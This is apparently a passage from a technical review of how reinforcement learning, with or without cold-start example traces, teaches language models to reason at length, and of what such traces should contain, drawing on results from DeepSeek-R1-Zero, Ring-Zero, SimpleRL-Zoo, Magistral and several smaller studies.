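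These openings did more than lengthen responses. Some other openings produced about twice as many tokens as "Okay" but scored lower than the model with no fixed opening. The finding may not apply to every model, since Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They also didn't study reinforcement learning on instruction-tuned models.

### Tasks that don't need written reasoning

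Even a model that often reasons carefully may stop if the reasoning doesn't help. In the formula above, *a* − *b* is then close to zero, so the reward doesn't favour longer traces. Zhou and colleagues' model fits this explanation, since its accuracy rose with an empty trace and a bonus for length didn't help.

Written reasoning can be a disadvantage. Nyandwi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models outscored thinking models, 58.4% to 54.1%, on LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments. The instruction-tuned models did so even though they skipped necessary steps more often (in 34.2% of responses versus 20.3%). The researchers think the test rewards quick recognition of an argument's structure.

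A tight length limit can also make reasoning lower a model's score. When Skywork AI limited its finished model to 1,024 tokens, the model scored 61.6% on MMMU, worse than the 68.9% it scored without a reasoning trace. A similar limit during training would reward short answers because long ones would often be unfinished.

This explanation fits Skywork's own instruction-only run less well. After a cold start, the company's model's rewards rose as its traces grew, so longer reasoning probably helped on those questions.

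### Do the amplified behaviours predict correct answers?

Nyandwi and colleagues studied which habits are more common in thinking models and whether responses with those habits are more often correct. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 models on six benchmarks, and GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in each. For every behaviour *x*, they calculated what they call its lift:

$$\mathrm{Lift}(x) = P(\text{correct} \mid x \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid x \text{ absent})$$

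Difficulty can distort this number, because models tend to express more doubt about hard questions. The researchers therefore also had the thinking version of Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH questions eight times, and compared responses to the same question. All the differences below are in percentage points:

| Behaviour | Much more common in thinking models | Lift, text models | Lift, image models | Difference on the same question |
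|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | Yes | +12.4 | +20.1 | +26.7 |
| Testing alternatives | Yes | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing doubt | Yes | −13.9 | −16.1 | +0.6 |
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | No | +79.6 | +72.2 | +30.5 |

Self-correction looks useful. Among responses to the same question, those that self-corrected did clearly better, while expressing doubt made almost no difference. Among responses that contained an error, those that self-corrected were correct 39 percentage points more often. These are only associations, since a model may correct itself more successfully when it already has a good idea of the answer.

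The very high figures for well-matched confidence may be unreliable because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled each response. It may have labelled confident reasoning overconfident partly because the answer was wrong. Automated labels can also be misleading about trends. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, revisions became less common during training according to one of the two language-model judges, but more common according to human experts.

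In the same work, the researchers had Olmo 3 continue partial solutions, some of which contained arithmetic errors they had inserted. After reinforcement learning, the model soon wrote "wait" in 73.7% of continuations that followed an error and 25.4% of those that didn't. The word therefore still tended to indicate a mistake, despite many false alarms.

Before reinforcement learning, 33.1% of responses from Olmo 3's Think version already expressed doubt, compared with 1.0% for the Instruct version. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces teaches a model to reproduce the hesitation and corrections in them, whether or not either helps.

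### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible. Training on direct answers can leave a model that rarely checks its work, reinforcement learning can settle on the brief style that remains, and an easy task can remove any benefit from reasoning longer. The remedy depends on which problem limits a particular model. It needs better examples or openings if it rarely reasons, and harder questions if reasoning doesn't improve its answers.

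One experiment could separate them by starting from a single base model with public training data. Researchers would fine-tune three versions on the same questions. One would learn direct answers, another would learn answers with real checks but no words like "Wait", and the last would learn direct answers with "Wait" added but no check after it. All three would then get the same format instruction and the same GRPO training, once on questions that need written working and once on questions that don't. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

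| Main cause of short traces | Where useful long traces should develop |
|---|---|
| Missing words | Mainly in the version with "Wait" added |
| Missing examples of checking | Mainly in the version with real checks |
| A brief style takes over | In any version, if researchers supply an opening that leads to careful reasoning |
| The task doesn't need reasoning | In all versions on the harder questions, and in none on the easier ones |

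Before reinforcement learning, the researchers would also sample several thousand responses from each version to measure how often it checks its work and how much accuracy improves when it does. The 512 traces with "Wait" already partly test the missing-words explanation. They gave a base model plenty of access to the word, but its responses still became shorter.

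## When does reinforcement learning work without cold-start data?

A template and a simple reward can be enough to produce long, accurate reasoning, at least in a large base model. The strongest evidence is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from a 671-billion-parameter base model without example traces. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer from 16 tries raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average for human competitors.

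The run was also large. Each step used 32 questions, and the run went through the training set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions, compared with the 15,000 that Skywork AI used.

The traces grew steadily into the thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common partway through training. In one trace, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation.

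The reward did not depend on language, and DeepSeek suggests that some traces mixed English and Chinese because the base model's training data was mostly in those two languages. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's paper on its first reasoning models, reports that models in early experiments also mixed languages, in their case English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral largely fixed this by translating a tenth of its English problems into other languages and adding a reward of 0.1 when the question, trace and answer were all in the same language.

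The base model had already seen worked reasoning in pretraining, including answers by OpenAI's models, which weakens the claim that the reasoning arose from nothing. DeepSeek says it didn't add AI-written text deliberately, but it believes this exposure let the base model write plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without supervised traces after pretraining. It doesn't show whether a model that had never seen worked reasoning would learn it this way, because DeepSeek didn't train a base model without such text.

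### Zero RL with a trillion parameters

In July 2026, researchers at Ant Group, Renmin University of China and other universities extended zero RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of which are active for each token. They also trained a model with 104 billion parameters. They trained both models with equally weighted accuracy and format rewards.

The table gives results from *Ring-Zero* on AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Only the rows labelled "zero RL" involve no supervised traces:

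| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion, zero RL | 71.2 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| 104 billion, imitating an RL-trained model | 86.2 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
| 1 trillion, zero RL | 89.1 | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| 1 trillion, imitating its own shortened traces | 92.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| 1 trillion, the same plus more RL | 93.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 |

Zero RL took the larger model to 84.2% on AIME 2026, while the leading models in the comparison scored between 89.8% and 98.3%. To close most of that gap, the researchers returned to supervised training. They collected the larger model's shortest correct traces, had it remove redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. These traces are cold-start data, even though the model generated them.

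For the smaller model, imitation scored 15 points higher than zero RL on AIME 2024. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) similarly reports that training a base model on a small number of example traces improved it more than zero RL did. After training on the examples, the model's reasoning included more alternative approaches and more comments on the reasoning itself. Even when zero RL works, imitation can therefore be the better option for a particular model if a stronger model is available to imitate.

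The trillion-parameter run also provides evidence on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Early in training, the share of problems solved by at least one of 1,024 tries rose, then levelled off, while accuracy on a single try kept improving. The researchers conclude that training first uncovers solutions the base model almost never writes, then makes them more reliable. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found a larger effect in a base model with 24 billion parameters. After zero RL, the model was 13 to 30 points more likely to solve a competition problem at least once, and the gap persisted with up to 128 tries. *DeepSeekMath* had found no such improvement, so the answer probably depends on the model and how it is trained.

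### Why longer traces are weak evidence

Several experiments in *Ring-Zero*, all on the 104-billion-parameter model, show how responses can grow without better reasoning.

In one experiment, the format reward required only a pair of think tags. Responses quickly got longer while the reward stayed flat. Reading the responses showed that the model was answering the question and then writing garbled text without stopping. A stricter rule stopped this growth. It also required answer tags and gave credit only if the response ended right after the closing answer tag. From response length alone, the model in the first run would have seemed to be learning to think for longer.

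Even with the strict rule, responses to easy questions that the model answered correctly on its first attempt kept growing throughout training, though the extra length wasn't needed. The researchers call this "length inertia". GRPO makes no update based on a question if all its rollouts are correct and follow the format, so the growth on easy questions probably came from habits the model learned on harder ones.

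With a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000, the average response was nearly twice as long, but the reward was barely higher. Responses were longer across all problems, rather than mainly on difficult ones.

Much of this growth in length depended on how the researchers calculated the loss. At first they summed it over every token, so a correct response of 2,000 tokens had ten times the total influence of one with 200. When they instead divided by each response's length, as the original GRPO does, length stayed flat. The same division made wrong answers longer in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, but its effect depends on how often the model is right.

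Response length can also be misleading in smaller models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that Mistral-7B's long responses were incoherent and mixed several languages. Most of the paper's Qwen2.5 models also wrote more after training, but didn't check or reconsider their work more often. The paper therefore tracked how many responses hit the length limit, measured the length of the rest separately, and used GPT-4o to label specific habits such as verification.

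### How results vary with the base model

Most early attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. One of the largest, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used a template like DeepSeek's, about 129,000 questions, and PPO instead of GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in answer tags and 0 otherwise, with no separate format reward. The base models often followed the template from the start, and the accuracy reward soon made them do so consistently.

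Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek had trained by zero RL from the same base. Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many steps, but each step used 64 responses to each of 128 questions. At that size, 1,200 steps come to about 9.8 million responses, nearly twice as many as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run, so their success doesn't mean that a short run with little compute is enough.

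Performance soon levelled off with only the 7,500 training problems from MATH, while larger and more varied question sets kept raising reward and response length. In the 7-billion-parameter model, both began rising faster around step 680, and the researchers noticed more pronounced reflection in its responses from then on. They also report that correct responses with words like "wait" were longer than the average response, but this is weak evidence that reflection helps, since a longer response is more likely to contain such a word.

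*SimpleRL-Zoo* tests whether the approach works outside the Qwen family. The researchers trained ten base models on about 8,000 school and competition problems each, with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy rose in all ten, but the starting points and the changes in behaviour differed widely. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for seven of the models:

| Base model | Before | After | Change in reasoning habits |
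|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | Little change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | Much more checking and listing of cases |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | Much more checking and listing of cases |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | Checking and backtracking rose from near zero to about half of responses |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | Broke problems into steps more often |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | Already common, little change |
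| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | Already common, little change |

Mistral-Small-24B is the best example of a model developing a reasoning habit it had barely shown before. In one case it substituted its first solution back into the original expression, saw that it failed, and wrote "let's try another possibility". The Qwen models improved by about as many points with little change in their habits, so accuracy can rise without an "aha moment". About two thirds of Mistral-7B's average improvement came from grade-school problems, and the model still solved almost nothing on AIME.

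### When a strict format reward does harm

The format reward itself can make weaker models fail. The same researchers tested a rule that gave a response −1 if its answer wasn't in a box. Llama-3.1-8B often failed to use the box. Its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the rule from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its traces became much shorter.

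The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain Llama's failure. Suppose a model writes eight responses to the question about multiples of 3 and 5. Three reach the correct answer, 47, but don't put it in a box. The only boxed answer is 53, which is wrong. If a wrong answer in a box gets 0 and any answer without a box gets −1, the boxed 53 has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven responses, including the three correct ones, have −0.38. The model learns to use boxes, but the update also discourages the reasoning that led to 47.

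The stricter rule in *Ring-Zero* improved training because its much larger model could follow it. Strict rules are most harmful when a model often finds the right answer but rarely gives it in the required format. For such models, *SimpleRL-Zoo* recommends a looser format, as long as a program can still check the answer. It also used simpler prompts for its weaker models because complicated ones often made training unstable.

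### Successes from instruction-tuned models

Two projects from 2025 are more relevant to instruction-tuned models, which may already have a habit of answering briefly.

*Magistral* describes how Mistral trained Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 using reinforcement learning alone. The paper reports a gain of nearly 50% on AIME 2024 and a score of 90% with majority voting. It also reports that training mostly preserved or improved the starting model's ability to follow instructions and call functions. Mistral Medium 3 evidently had those skills already, which suggests it was instruction-tuned.

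Besides specifying a format, Mistral's prompt told the model to draft its thoughts as if on scratch paper and to "be as casual and as long as you want" until it was confident of the answer. Mistral found that this wording made the model's token choices more varied and improved exploration. An instruction-tuned model should be especially responsive to such a request, so asking for long, informal reasoning, as well as for tags, may have contributed to the success.

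A response with a formatting mistake got a reward of 0, and its answer wasn't checked. Correct formatting earned 0.1, and a correct answer added 0.9. Mistral also made several changes to GRPO that should help preserve rare reasoning. It let unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update, left out groups of responses that all got the same reward, and stopped dividing the loss by the length of each response.

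The other example starts from models that are clearly instruction-tuned. In *MM-Eureka*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, on 15,616 school mathematics problems with images, without cold-start data. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for using the required tags. Accuracy and response length rose as the 7-billion-parameter model trained. The trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.3% on a test covering mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 70.3% for a Qwen2.5-VL model with more than twice as many parameters.

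Vision-R1-Zero started from the same 7-billion-parameter model but improved by only about a point on its benchmarks. The two projects used different questions and tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the lack of a cold start alone can't explain why one run did so much better.

Filtering may be part of the reason. During training, Meng and colleagues removed questions whose responses were all correct or all wrong. Without this filter, accuracy rose at first, then fell almost to zero, and responses became much shorter. The 32-billion-parameter model had further collapses. The researchers trained it in two stages, and in the second they added a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

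Skywork AI's instruction-only run also collapsed late in training, and these results suggest causes other than missing examples. *Ring-Zero* describes another cause. Large training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The researchers' training runs collapsed within about 800 steps until they corrected for this difference. A cold start might make a run less fragile, but a collapse without one isn't good evidence that the model couldn't learn to reason.

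Meng and colleagues found it hard to add knowledge through reinforcement learning. They attribute their models' improvement to a higher probability of answers the models could already produce.

### Reasoning in open-ended conversation

A program can check answers in mathematics, but not in most conversation. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to reason before writing responses such as meal plans and essay outlines. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored the final response.

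They tried this with and without a cold start on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For the cold start, they fine-tuned the models on Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses to 6,000 prompts. These responses included simulated reasoning traces because Gemini's real ones weren't available. They then trained the models with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. They also trained a version of each reasoning model that answered directly. Any cold start for these versions used Gemini's responses without the traces.

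The table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks after GRPO:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No cold start, answers directly | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| No cold start, reasons first | 15.6 | 29.0 |
| Cold start, answers directly | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Cold start, reasons first | 35.4 | 34.7 |

Zero RL worked surprisingly well, producing reasoning models that beat the developers' instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, which scored 10.1 and 23.1. Llama's traces and answers both got longer during training.

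The cold start helped much more, especially for Llama, but most of its benefit doesn't seem to come from the reasoning traces. It added 19.8 points for the Llama model that reasons and 22.3 for the one that answers directly. For Qwen, it added 5.7 and 7.5. The models that answer directly never saw a trace, so they must have gained from Gemini's responses. Reasoning added about 5 to 6 points without a cold start and 3 to 4 with one. In this setting, cold-start data seems to mainly teach a base model to be a good assistant, and useful reasoning doesn't seem to require it.

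An instruction-tuned model has already had that kind of training, so a cold start might matter less for it. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test this. They also got good results from the instruction-tuned versions, but always fine-tuned them on Gemini's examples before reinforcement learning.

### Paying for longer attempts

If a model rarely writes long traces, developers can also reward length directly. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, begin with a simple argument about why such traces are rare. If a model has at least a fixed chance *ε* of stopping at each token, the probability of a response with *L* tokens is at most

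$$(1-\varepsilon)^{L-1}$$

With a 0.1% chance of stopping at each token, this gives a limit of 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 5,000. Real models are much less likely to stop in the middle of a calculation than after an answer, so the formula overstates the problem for a model that has learned to keep working. It is more accurate for a model that tends to finish early.

The length reward penalizes only wrong answers. The target length for each question is somewhat longer than the original model's response, and a wrong answer loses 0.3 for every 9,000 tokens it falls short. A second penalty applies when a response keeps repeating the same ten-token sequences.

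This gives the model something to learn from questions it always gets wrong. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, but four reach the target length and the other four fall 3,000 tokens short. The short ones lose 0.1, so after the usual normalisation their advantage is −1, while the longer ones get +1. With an accuracy reward alone, all eight would have an advantage of zero.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Base with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 30.2% before training, 49.4% after ordinary GSPO, and 53.8% with the length reward and repetition penalty. A second stage with a higher token limit raised the average to 56.3%. With standard GRPO, the length reward raised the average from 43.6% to 46.9%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell slightly.

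Zhou and colleagues found that a bonus for every token produced longer responses about images but no better accuracy. Unlike theirs, the newer method leaves the reward for correct answers unchanged, discourages repetition and uses mathematics problems that benefit from longer reasoning. The repetition penalty seems necessary because, with the length reward alone, the model filled more of the extra length with repeated text, although accuracy still rose.

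### Which conditions seem to matter

Reinforcement learning without cold-start data worked better on larger models in two studies. Hu and colleagues applied the same method to four sizes of Qwen2.5. The trained models scored 1.0% on AIME 2024 with 0.5 billion parameters, 3.5% with 1.5 billion, 17.9% with 7 billion and 48.1% with 32 billion. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* passed 89% after 3,600 steps, while the 104-billion-parameter version was still below 72% after 5,200. The smaller version also needed a specially designed reward before it organised its reasoning clearly and checked its work, which the larger version did without that reward.

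**Pretraining data.** Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.3% before any reinforcement learning, while the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B reached only 22.0% after it, so size can't explain the gap. *SimpleRL-Zoo* points to the large amount of synthetic text in Qwen's pretraining. Traces can also hint at where a style came from. The trillion-parameter model sometimes wrote that it had had a "brain fart" or would "wing it", phrases its developers think it picked up from internet forums.

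**Difficulty.** How hard the training questions should be depends on the model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-7B did worse as the training problems got harder, and on the hardest set its training broke down because it so rarely earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B was instead less accurate after training on easier problems, and on the easiest set its responses became shorter. A capable instruction-tuned model trained on easy questions could well have the same problems.

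For *Magistral*, Mistral filtered mathematics problems carefully by difficulty. It started with about 700,000 and kept 38,000. It first had an older model attempt each problem 16 times and removed those that were too easy or that the model never solved. It then trained another model on the remaining problems and used this stronger model to reassess the difficulty of the whole collection. A single pass with the older model would have discarded many hard problems as impossible.

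DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and response length jumped after DeepSeek doubled its token limit, which suggests that a low limit can hold back a model that already uses its tokens well. The comparison of 16,000- and 32,000-token limits suggests that raising the limit too early may only make responses longer. *Ring-Zero* began with a limit of 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps until it reached 64,000.

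Some apparent successes without cold-start data may depend on examples from an earlier stage of training. Wang and colleagues also trained the finished version of Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without a long trace. Ordinary GSPO raised its average from 47.7% to 68.2%, far above what the base version reached, though the two versions were trained on different questions. But Qwen3-4B also has a thinking mode, so it had already learned to write long traces. Mistral and Alibaba haven't published the full training data for Mistral Medium 3 or Qwen2.5-VL, and those models may have learned from reasoning traces too.

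## How much cold-start data is needed, and what should it contain?

Developers have used between a few thousand and about 3.1 million example traces. Controlled experiments suggest that a thousand traces can be enough for a narrow task if those traces show the model a useful habit it lacks. Most of these experiments fixed the number of traces and varied their content, so they provide better evidence about what to include than about the minimum amount.

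### A thousand traces for a number puzzle

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same PPO training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did badly at first, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

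The researchers looked for four habits in the models' responses: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and its checking and backtracking increased as its score rose. To find out whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers taught Llama the habits and repeated the reinforcement learning.

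Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the example traces and was told to use only certain reasoning habits in each dataset. One dataset had backtracking alone, three combined it with one other habit, and a fifth had all four. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 traces from one dataset at a time. Llama then improved substantially during reinforcement learning and could match or exceed Qwen.

One control dataset had empty traces, and another had traces filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real ones. Llama reached only 30 to 35% with these datasets, so neither the format nor the extra length explains its improvement. The empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it started with. Cold-start data with the right tags but no reasoning can therefore make a capable model worse at learning to reason.

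After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning led it to check and backtrack more, but to set fewer intermediate goals and work backwards less. Each of those last two habits survived when the examples paired only it with backtracking. All five datasets included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether any other habit would have been enough by itself.

Examples from outside Countdown also worked. Gandhi and colleagues had a larger Qwen model rewrite mathematical web pages as questions, thoughts and answers. They made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and one with very few. Llama matched Qwen after further pretraining on the first set and reinforcement learning on Countdown, but improved little with the second set.

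### Do the answers have to be correct?

Gandhi and colleagues also made a version of the four-habit dataset that contained only wrong solutions. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well with this version as with correct solutions. A failed attempt can still show a model how to try a combination, notice that the result is too high, and try another. Reinforcement learning can then correct the model's mistakes. In this experiment, the traces were useful for teaching the model how to work through a problem, and the correctness of their content mattered much less.

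Cai and colleagues found something similar with an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They collected long Countdown traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and sorted them by whether the answer was correct, incorrect or unreadable. Models given a cold start on each group earned similar rewards by the end of reinforcement learning. Even the model trained on incorrect traces finished slightly ahead of one with no cold start.

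A model can learn from a trace that fails to solve its question, but the trace apparently has to address that question. When the researchers paired questions with traces written for other questions, accuracy after reinforcement learning was 0% on all three tasks they tried. They think the model had learned the mismatched pairs too firmly to unlearn them.

Wrong answers mattered more in a study of questions with images. In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on traces from larger Qwen models, then used GRPO. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

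| Cold-start traces | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 48.8 |
| Correct answers only | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| Answers not checked | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 45.2 | 48.3 |

Wrong traces raised the starting score by 5 points, which supports the idea that a model can learn from their form. But after GRPO, the model scored half a point lower than the one with no cold start. This model could improve by almost 9 points through reinforcement learning alone, whereas Llama had barely used the habits that Countdown required. Wrong traces may therefore help mainly when they supply something the model lacks. Removing wrong traces still seems worthwhile when a program can easily check the answers.

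### How many wrong turns to include

If backtracking is useful, developers need to decide how much of it to put in the examples. Cai and colleagues tested this on three tasks by having programs write the traces, which let them control how many times each one followed a wrong path and turned back. Besides Countdown and Sudoku, they used Arc 1D, in which the model works out a rule from examples and applies it to a row of numbers. The table shows the number of backtracks that worked best in each case:

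| Task | Accuracy before training | Best number of backtracks | Final accuracy with that number | Final accuracy with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

One backtrack per trace added 31 points on Countdown. On Arc 1D, accuracy fell as the number of backtracks increased. Sudoku was more sensitive to the number, and training broke down with either one backtrack or ten.

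Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples. Three tasks are little evidence for this, and starting accuracies of 1.8% and 0.4% don't show much difference in difficulty. The tasks also differ in how much search they require. A solver can try a small set of rules on Arc 1D, but a wrong digit in Sudoku may cause a contradiction many steps later. The amount of search may explain the pattern better than difficulty does.

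The Sudoku results also show how training can stall without useful examples. The reward was 0.1 for the right format and 0.9 for a correct answer. Without a cold start, the average reward stayed at 0.1, which suggests that the model learned to use the tags but almost never solved a puzzle.

### When short traces are enough

Short traces with little or no backtracking can also help. Cai and colleagues first used reinforcement learning, without a cold start, to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of eight tasks. They collected correct traces from these copies, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning with different problems. The traces were usually around 1,000 tokens long and rarely contained words like "wait".

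This short cold start improved the final result on six of the eight tasks. The exceptions were Countdown and Sudoku, the two that a program can solve by systematic search. On the other six tasks, the benefit can't have come from learning to write long, hesitant traces.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the traces came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the new model could start from what those models had learned. A single run with the same total amount of training might have done as well. The result still suggests that such traces are a practical source of cold-start data for a task the model can partly learn without help.

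Short traces worked much worse when the training examples and the test covered different subjects. In *Warm Up Before You Train*, Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-3B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Its score on MATH, initially 43.8%, fell to 11% after training on short solutions from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, but rose to 54.0% after training on long traces from QwQ-32B.

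Training on the long traces also raised the model's scores from 32.5% to 47.8% on programming problems and from 29.2% to 38.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The traces contained no programming or history, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps how to work through possibilities and check them. When trained on short solutions, it seems to have learned mainly how to solve puzzles about knights and knaves.

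### Replacing questions with puzzles

Shrestha and colleagues wanted to train models for subjects with few suitable questions. They used no more than 100 questions from each subject for reinforcement learning, but the puzzle stage before it used about 4,500 traces. They didn't remove traces with wrong answers. The table shows how many percentage points the 3-billion-parameter model gained over its original score in each subject:

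| Questions for reinforcement learning | Without puzzle traces | With puzzle traces |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from MATH | +14.0 | +20.7 |
| 50 programming problems | +24.3 | +29.3 |
| 100 from physics | +10.0 | +15.9 |
| 100 from history | +14.8 | +10.8 |

The model scored 64.5% with the puzzle traces and 100 MATH questions, compared with 63.2% after training on all 7,500 questions without the traces. The method replaced thousands of competition problems with puzzles that a program can generate in any quantity. It didn't reduce the total amount of data nearly as much, and it needed a strong reasoning model to write the traces.

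The history result shows a disadvantage of teaching a model to reason at length. Without the puzzle stage, the model learned to give very short answers to history questions, which often test recall. The model that had learned from long traces had more trouble adapting, but it usually kept more of its ability in other subjects. The model that skipped the puzzle stage lost 13.8 points on MATH when it was trained on programming alone.

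The researchers also compared the puzzle traces with s1K, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen traces from many subjects. Both sets raised the 3-billion-parameter model to about 54% on MATH. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the puzzles raised the score from 55.6% to 77.4%, while s1K lowered it to 51.5%. Careful selection therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, even when the questions cover the subject of the test. The comparison doesn't show that puzzles are better material, because the puzzle set was 4.5 times as large.

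### Choosing a mix of reasoning patterns

Gandhi and colleagues chose their four habits by hand. A more recent method lets a language model choose patterns to suit the weaknesses of the model in training. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning*, call the method Tailor. It works as follows:

1. The student, the model in training, attempts some questions, and a program marks its answers.
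2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, compares three failed attempts with a successful one and writes an instruction for avoiding the mistakes.
3. Repeating this produces 25 instructions. They might ask for reasoning from the goal downwards or from the known facts upwards, or for a check at a particular point.
4. DeepSeek-V3 solves a new set of questions, following one of the instructions each time, and the student learns to imitate its traces.

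The final dataset had 8,000 traces, based on only 500 logic puzzles or 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The student trained on about 16 solutions per puzzle or 8 per mathematics problem, often reached in different ways. Reinforcement learning then used 10,000 questions.

To test whether variety helped, Yao and colleagues increased the number of instructions from 4 to 25 while keeping the dataset at 8,000 traces. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model did better after reinforcement learning when the dataset used more instructions. GRPO benefits from variety, but each new instruction also addressed more of the student's mistakes, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

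Tailor also usually beat traces written with Gandhi and colleagues' prompts for their four habits. The exception was on grade-school mathematics with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Yao and colleagues suspect was too small to learn so many patterns. A varied dataset may therefore help only models with enough capacity to learn from it.

Completely correct traces written by a program were a poor starting point. On the grade-school problems, the student trained on them had one of the best scores before reinforcement learning but then improved less than with Tailor. For a logic puzzle, the program went through the characters one at a time in nearly identical sentences, which might have taught the student little besides one fixed routine. Cai and colleagues succeeded with program-written traces, so automatic writing itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

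### Does a better start lead to a better finish?

These results also suggest that developers shouldn't choose cold-start data only by how well the model scores after imitating it. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* disagrees, reporting a strong correlation between that score and the final one. Its evidence comes from five kinds of traces, again with Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

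| Cold-start traces | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces from a 32B model | 49.5 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary traces from a 7B model | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| A wrong solution, then "Wait", then a correct one | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| A description of the image, then a solution | 46.3 | 48.9 |
| A draft, criticism of it, then a revision | 45.9 | 49.5 |

The kind of trace with the highest score before GRPO also had the highest score afterwards, but among the other four kinds, starting and final scores were almost uncorrelated. Drafts with criticism had the lowest starting score and the third-highest final score. A short trial run of reinforcement learning would be a better guide than the starting score alone.

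The third row also shows a risk of artificial reflection. Its traces joined a wrong solution to a correct one with a fixed sentence about reconsidering the problem. The model trained on them finished slightly below the one with no cold start. The traces taught the model to write the wrong solution as well as the correction, and the fixed sentence appeared whether or not the first attempt gave any reason for doubt.

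Selecting traces for natural reflection didn't help much either. The researchers took 10,000 correct traces containing reflective phrases from a 32-billion-parameter model and compared them with 10,000 chosen at random from the same model's correct traces. The model fine-tuned on the random traces did better after GRPO. The reflective phrases may have come mostly from a certain type of question, so the two sets could differ in other ways, but selecting for such phrases isn't a reliable way to choose cold-start data.

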